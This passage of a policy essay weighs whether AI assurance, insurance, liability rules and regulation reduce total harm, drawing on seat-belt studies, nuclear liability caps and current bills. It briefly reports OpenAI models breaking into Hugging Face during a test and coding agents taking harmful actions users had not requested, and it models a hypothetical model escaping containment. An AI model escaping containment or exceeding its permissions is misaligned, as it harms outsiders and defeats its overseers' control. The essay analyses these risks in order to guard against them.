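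Only the growth that assurance causes should count against it. If use would have grown eightfold without the test, harm would have reached £800,000, and the test prevented £640,000 of it. Among the historical cases, British boiler deaths fell after the 1860s while the number of boilers rose, and there is little sign that inspection caused much of that rise.

### Air travel grew and deaths fell

Airlines worldwide carried roughly seven times as many passengers a year in the 2010s as in the 1970s. With that growth, total deaths would have risen unless deaths per passenger fell by at least about 86%. Crashes killed well over 1,000 people in a typical year of the 1970s and about 500 in a typical year of the 2010s, so deaths per passenger must have fallen by more than 90%.

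Certification and crash investigations helped make flying safer, but so did better engines, navigation and training. Cheaper fares probably explain much of the growth in air travel.

Earlier, in the mid-1930s, deaths per mile on American airlines did not fall as traffic grew, so total deaths rose.

### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

People can also lose a safety gain by using the safer product more recklessly, which economists call risk compensation. If the companies in the example responded to the certificate by giving their agents jobs twice as risky, the harm per company would fall only to £40. Total harm would then return to its original level if two and a half times as many companies used agents.

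The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in 1975. American rules from 1966 required cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found no reduction in deaths. He concluded that better-protected drivers took more risks, so they had more accidents, and that some of the harm shifted from people in cars to pedestrians.

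Most of the later studies here found that any extra risk-taking by drivers fell far short of cancelling the safety benefits. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking but thought the safety devices' benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing seat belts reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the American road safety agency had estimated.

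Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belts had made drivers reckless, did not increase in the main estimates. A few alternative estimates do show an increase, mostly those that give more weight to states with more people.

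Airbags and antilock brakes may be different. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the basic theory. He says economists still debate the size of the effect in particular cases.

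A certificate may be more likely than a seat belt to encourage risk-taking, because its purpose is to make people feel safe, though none of these studies tested that.

### What was the limit on nuclear liability worth?

The American limit on nuclear liability helped a dangerous technology spread, though it isn't a form of assurance. Economists have tried to measure how much the limit was worth. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, describe two ways such a limit could increase harm. Power companies may build more reactors than they would if they had to pay for all the damage, and may run them less carefully. An operator owes outsiders nothing more once the damage passes the limit.

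Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated what insurance above the liability limit would have cost. To do this, they fitted a curve showing how likely accidents of each size were, using what insurers charged to cover the first $160 million of damage and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes report a correction to the original calculation, which had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. In fact, insurers paid for the first $160 million of damage from any accident. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used a different method, based on engineers' studies of possible accidents.

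| Subsidy per reactor per year | Before the limit rose in 1988 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dubin and Rothwell** | $60 million | $22 million |
| **Heyes and Liston-Heyes** | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| **Congressional Budget Office** | no estimate | $0.6 million |

Even $22 million is fairly small for a large reactor, which can produce about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It comes to about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that an extra $6 million a year in premiums would raise the cost of power from a new plant by 1%, which would probably change few decisions about whether to build.

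I don't put much weight on any of these figures. Heyes wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that his estimate and the one it corrected were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk, and he thought nobody did. The budget office's figure is also hard to reproduce. It describes an accident that would do $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year, not $600,000.

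The first two estimates also assume that operators would have bought the extra insurance. Horst (2006) argues in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* that this exaggerates the subsidy, because some owners would have closed their plants instead. If a reactor earns $10 million a year and full insurance would cost $60 million, the limit is worth only $10 million to the owner.

But without the limit, that reactor would not be running. A modest subsidy can therefore have a large effect on the number of reactors. According to Heyes and Liston-Heyes, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that Canada's limit had been a prerequisite for building the company's Point Lepreau station. The company had an interest in saying so, because opponents were then challenging the limit in court.

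There is even less evidence about whether the limit made operators careless. Horst notes that Dubin and Rothwell did not find that plants in crowded areas adopted safety improvements any faster, although an accident there would do more damage. Weak incentives could explain this, but so could regulators who treated all plants alike. An economist who testified in the Canadian case was sure that the limit made accidents more likely, but said nobody could calculate by how much (Regulation quotes the exchange).

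Building more reactors may not have increased total harm, because power companies might otherwise have burned coal. Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimate that the expected damage from nuclear accidents in Canada is typically less than 1 Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour. They cite an estimate of 3.5 cents for the environmental harm from Ontario's existing coal plants, even with equipment to clean the smoke. The nuclear figure leaves out waste and rests on the same shaky method, but the comparison shows that a new technology's effect on total harm depends partly on what it replaces.

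Trout makes a related argument about AI. He thinks that raising a developer's liability limit far above $200 billion would reduce AI activity without making anyone more careful, and that AI's benefits justify keeping insurance affordable. But less activity would be better if the lost activity would have done more harm than good.

### Do users give trusted agents more freedom?

People seem to give AI agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without asking them to approve each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

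Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. People who trusted the agent from the start were presumably more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the figures may overstate how much trust grew. This trust also came with experience, and the data don't show whether a certificate would have the same effect.

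The main reply to the worry that assurance raises total harm by spreading a technology is that people use unreliable systems anyway, so assurance mostly improves use that would have happened without it. Claude Code's users are a good example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of the agent's permission requests and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks turned off.

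Anthropic now offers an automatic check that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This is the maker's own safeguard, not outside assurance, but the same arithmetic applies. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

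If the check caused the whole difference, it removed about 62% of the harm, and use would have to grow to about 2.6 times its original level to cancel that reduction. Among business customers, people who used the check produced about 25% more code changes. With 25% more use, total harm would still fall by about half.

This is only a rough illustration, because Anthropic was promoting the feature, most sessions were never flagged, and people who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work. Counting code changes also misses any new customers the feature attracted and any users who began giving the agent more dangerous jobs.

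### When the number of uses hardly matters

Every new reactor adds its own chance of a meltdown, so it makes sense to multiply the risk per reactor by the number of reactors. Some severe AI risks don't grow with the number of customers in this way. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, and no customer was using them. The break-in would have been about as likely if OpenAI had had half or twice as many customers.

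What mattered was how capable the models were and how well OpenAI had contained them. A safeguard that made each customer's agent 80% safer would not have reduced that danger, and fivefold growth in sales would not directly have increased it. (Sales do matter for some other severe risks. A criminal needs access to a model, for example, and a fault in a popular one can hit many companies at once.)

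Growth could still increase the danger indirectly by funding more capable models. For example, training from human feedback helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted, and sales of such products help developers pay for the next generation of models.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. No one seems to have estimated how much of developers' revenue depends on reliability, and investors might have funded the same models anyway. Spending on AI has also grown much faster than agents' reliability has improved, so reliability can't explain most of the growth.

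Suppose a developer trains five generations of models in a decade, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. If sales of certified products pay for a sixth generation within the decade, the chance rises to about 5.9%, however safe those products are for customers. If the developer instead spends the money on containment that halves the risk from each of the five generations, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If the developer does both, the chance is about 3%.

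A shop that buys a certified refund agent has no say in which of these the developer chooses.

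## What would make the market pay to prevent AI catastrophes?

Customers won't pay to contain a developer's next model, so the developer has to. It probably won't spend enough unless the law charges it for the risk in advance or stops it from going ahead until someone has tested the model. Compulsory insurance, at the amounts now under discussion, would be only a weak charge for that risk. Of the bills before the US Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring testing before a developer can go ahead.

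To compare the proposals, imagine a developer testing a new model internally. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model will escape and do $100 billion of harm to outsiders before it goes on sale. Better containment would cost $200 million a year and halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth the cost. But if the developer can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, containment saves it just $100 million a year in expected damages, and it won't spend the money.

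A richer developer might pay for containment. If it could pay the whole $100 billion and expected a court to make it do so, containment would save it $500 million a year, and nobody would need a new scheme. Investors value some developers at far more than $100 billion, but an accident like this would wipe out part of that value, and the victims might have to prove negligence to get any compensation.

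### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, wants the law to require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each policy would have to provide at least about $2 billion in coverage. It could not exclude attacks with weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or harm from large numbers of AI agents. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

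Developers would pay through their premiums. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy covering a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10% of its limit each year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5%. At 6 to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but he thinks ordinary insurers would mostly refuse to write policies much above $500 million.

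Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. In a blog post, he describes this as the carrot. The stick is a threat to make insurance companies cover the developers jointly, which would cost the developers more. A mutual could borrow its members' engineers. If five members shared losses equally, each would bear $400 million of a $2 billion claim, so each would have a reason to check on the others that it wouldn't have if every developer insured itself through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers.

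Trout thinks a broad, shallow requirement would do much less. If the law made many developers and deployers carry $100 million of cover for AI harms in general, insurers would compete for the new customers, keep prices down and learn how large the risk was as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Otherwise, catastrophes would be a small part of a large portfolio, and an insider told Trout that work on them might land on "someone's already crowded desk". The largest companies would use their captive insurers and carry on much as before.

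His narrow version is better targeted, but a $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of the harm in the $100 billion example. If the insurer priced the risk exactly, the premium would be $20 million a year without better containment and $10 million with it. Containment would then be worth $110 million a year to the developer, still far less than it costs. For the price of insurance alone to justify containment, the policy would have to cover about $20 billion.

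The insurance requirement would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse coverage. A developer that couldn't legally train a model without a policy would have to accept the insurer's conditions. But better containment would save the insurer only $10 million a year in claims while costing the developer $200 million, and if the insurer is a mutual, the developers it covers own it. Those developers do have more at stake than their policies, because they share a reputation.

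An insurer can also protect itself by keeping its customers' legal duties light. Trout admits that a single insurer covering a whole industry may prefer low standards if courts judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry. He would instead make developers liable for catastrophes even if no one was careless. He also cites a study of the main American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers' lobbying had much influence.

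We can learn little from that study about a mutual owned by AI developers, and developers already try to shape the law themselves. A confidential draft bill by Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

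### Can anyone price a catastrophe that has never happened?

The premiums in the example assume the insurer knows that the chance of escape is 1%, but nobody knows the real chance. Trout points to nuclear insurers, who by the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was 1 in 20,000. He says the insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

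The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, early in the industry's life, fits the insurers' figure. But if "serious incident" means a core melt and the chance had stayed at 1 in 400, we would expect American reactors to have had about 11 more since then. They have had none, probably in part because the plants improved. Insurers would need to update their estimates much faster for AI, because a new model can differ from the last one far more than reactors differ from one year to the next.

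Trout argues that insurers handle foreseen dangers reasonably well, even when they can't measure them precisely, but do very badly with dangers they haven't thought of. He would therefore require the AI insurer to look systematically for new threats. One precedent is the "millennium bug", a fault that many people feared would make computers fail in 2000. The publicity led insurers to exclude losses from it and press their customers to fix the problem.

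He also thinks even crudely set premiums would help. An insurer that can't tell which developers are careful can still charge more to those that operate on a larger scale. This discourages developers from doing too much too fast, but it wouldn't encourage containment in the example, because the premium would be the same with or without it.

### Paying for harm that nobody could compensate

No payout could compensate anyone for human extinction, and no company or government would be left to pay it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making developers pay for the risk before such a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been an uninsurable catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

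Suppose the model in the example has a 10% chance of escaping each year, and one escape in ten becomes the $100 billion catastrophe. The others do about $10 million of harm each. Since the developer can pay only $20 billion, $80 billion of each catastrophe goes unpaid, or $800 million a year on average. Small escapes happen in 9% of years, so a court would have to add about $8.9 billion to the damages for each one to recover that sum. Containment that halved the number of escapes would then save the developer about $500 million a year, so the developer would pay for it.

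The scheme works in theory, but $8.9 billion is almost 900 times the harm the small escape caused. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages much above nine times the compensatory damages.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this constitutional problem and several practical ones. It may be hard to find small accidents that reliably indicate the risk of a large one. Juries' estimates would vary widely, and developers might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good engineers. The scheme also depends on the small escapes coming before the catastrophe. Otherwise the court has nothing to punish beforehand, although a developer that feared punishment might still have taken more care.

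Weil's proposal is also in tension with compulsory insurance. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but Weil, who contributed to their report, wants to expand them.

Trout proposes instead that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, and that the government cover the uninsurable disasters in return. If the developer in the example trained one model a year and the government knew the true risk, the fee would be $1 billion without better containment and $500 million with it. The developer would then willingly spend $200 million on containment, because the lower fee would save it $500 million.

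To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose they predict on average that 20% of them will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 35% do. Those 35% gain, and the rest lose because they make up 65% of the group instead of the predicted 80%. An expert who thinks most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

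A developer would still want to report low risks to keep its fee down. Trout suggests the government could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the risks to raise its rivals' fees. He also recommends basing the fee on a training run's computing power. Better containment would then hardly lower the fee unless the experts also rated each developer separately. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for much the same fault, because they depended on a plant's maximum power and gave operators no other reason to be careful.

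Some of the money would go to safety research. The government would top up developers' contributions to a total calculated by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. In the earlier example, a $10 million project would save each of five developers $4 million. If each gave $400,000, the government would raise their $2 million to $10 million. If one dropped out, the total would fall to $6.4 million, so a developer could no longer count on the others to fund the whole project. Trout says both the survey and the matching formula need more testing.

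### A government backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the nuclear scheme. Private insurers would pay first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and finally the government. CSIS's rough figures, taken from Trout and colleagues, are about $500 million from private insurers and the low tens of billions of dollars from the industry pool.

If the pool held $30 billion, taxpayers would pay $69.5 billion of the harm in the example. If five developers contributed equally to the pool, the one that caused the accident would pay $6 billion. If the law also limited its liability to that share, as it does for nuclear operators, the developer would lose much less than the $20 billion it would lose with no scheme. Better containment would then save it only about $33 million a year, a third of what it saved before.

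Containment would also benefit the other developers, who would owe $24 billion between them, but it would save all five developers only about $150 million a year in total. The government backstop would compensate victims far better than a bankrupt company could, but it would make prevention less attractive to the developer unless the government attached conditions or charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums in return for the backstop.

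CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers managed without it. But it can cause harm before anyone claims on it by encouraging developers to take more risks. CSIS recognises this danger and prefers the nuclear model to America's terrorism insurance programme, which, it notes, works in practice as a subsidy and seems to have created moral hazard.

The best reply is that the government would probably have to pay anyway. Trout and colleagues consider losses above $50 billion nearly impossible for ordinary private companies to insure. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The government would find it hard to refuse help in that situation. Investors could supply some money in advance by buying catastrophe bonds, and would lose that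 money if the disaster happened, but these bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

The law would also have to define exactly when the government pays. CSIS cites Merck's NotPetya claim, which the parties did not settle until January 2024, more than six years after the attack. It wants Congress to specify what kind of AI failure qualifies, how large the loss must be and which official decides. CSIS is mainly thinking of a fault in a widely used model that affects thousands of policyholders. The model in the example has no users yet, so Congress would have to include models that developers are still testing.

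### Licensed private verifiers

Another approach is to create a market in regulation. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in which developers who meet a licensed body's standards would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

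CSIS and its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, back a similar idea, which they call independent verification organisations. CSIS's account shows how far it had got by August 2026:

- **Connecticut** passed a law in June. The state can license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Companies take part voluntarily, and courts give some weight to the verification of a particular AI deployment.
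- **California** was considering a bill that would protect certified AI systems from some liability.
- **Ohio** had a bill in committee under which courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for harm of the kind the verifier had checked.
- **Congress** had a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and have it report every six months. The draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and make it responsible for licensing the verifiers.

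Illinois and New York already require frontier developers to get outside audits. CSIS points out that neither state licenses the auditors or attaches any legal consequence to what they find.

The legal rewards could backfire. Under Ohio's bill, victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid a serious risk. The verifier would in effect replace the court. If the developer in the example had passed a check on its containment, it might owe its victims nothing, and containment beyond what the verifier required would not reduce its damages. Trout and colleagues also warn against giving companies blanket immunity in return for a certificate, though some of them are insurers and would lose business if companies had that immunity.

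Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, just as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies. CSIS replies that a public body would license the verifiers, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. It adds that Connecticut and Ohio forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. These safeguards help, but developers would still choose their verifiers, and the threat of being banned did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest when the plants they audited chose them.

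The small number of developers makes the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. With five verifiers, each might have only one frontier client and a strong financial reason not to fail it.

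Governments would also struggle to judge verifiers by results, as Hadfield and Clark's approach requires. If each of five developers had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be 61%. If verifiers halved the risk, that would rise only to 78%. As with reactors, a clean record would be weak evidence of safety, so governments would have to inspect the verifiers' work.

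### Direct rules and public testing

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August). The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them for severe risks, so these developers have a reason to pay for such tests whether or not customers ask for them.

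The law may not cover the model in the example, though. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to a company's internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The 3% fine would also be small compared with the harm. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $1.5 billion.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

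Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. This should give verifiers steady paid work, because developers would need approval to sell their models. But the model in the example does its harm before release, so the testing would come too late unless verifiers started much earlier.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use private verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit could reveal the poor containment in the example, and the government might then step in, but the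 developer would not violate a federal standard by failing to fix it.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast their capabilities grew. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

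This is the only one of the three that would clearly test the model in the example before release. If the evaluators judged the containment too weak, the government could insist on improvements whatever they cost the developer. But the model might escape during training, before anyone tested it for internal use. Most of the measures would also not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

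Private schemes could delay rules like these, as voluntary boiler inspection did in Britain. Trout replies that private and public regulation often support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for airbags.

A weak federal law could also displace stronger state ones. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework proposed by then, but thinks the override makes it worse than nothing as written. None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had urged the Senate to let states have stronger laws, and to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards and require independent audits.

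### Which measures would create paid testing?

A measure can do a lot for safety without creating much of a market, and the reverse is also true.

| Measure | Who would pay for severe-risk testing? | Could it stop the model in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| **Trout's insurance requirement** | Developers, through their premiums | Yes, if the insurer refused cover without better containment |
| **Weil's punitive damages** | Developers that feared a large award | Perhaps, if they expected to pay for smaller escapes |
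| **CSIS's backstop** | Nobody, unless the government required it | Not by itself |
| **Connecticut's verifiers** | Companies that volunteer, mostly to check deployments | Probably not |
| **EU AI Act** | Developers and the public | Perhaps, if the research exemption doesn't apply |
| **MONITOR Act** | Probably developers | Only if testing began long before release |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Probably developers | Perhaps, if an audit led the government to step in |
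| **SAFE AI Act** | Mostly taxpayers | Yes, unless it escaped before the test |

Of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act might create the least business for private testers, because the government would do the main tests itself. Developers might still hire outsiders to find problems before the government's evaluators did.

The first new demand may come from a voluntary agreement instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to set standards for their internal controls and create independent boards to review their compliance by the end of January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making the commitments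 binding.

For now the companies can choose their own auditors, and no law penalises a company that misses the deadline. Under the agreement, the internal controls should monitor "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Semafor. Some auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided which dangers the controls should detect.
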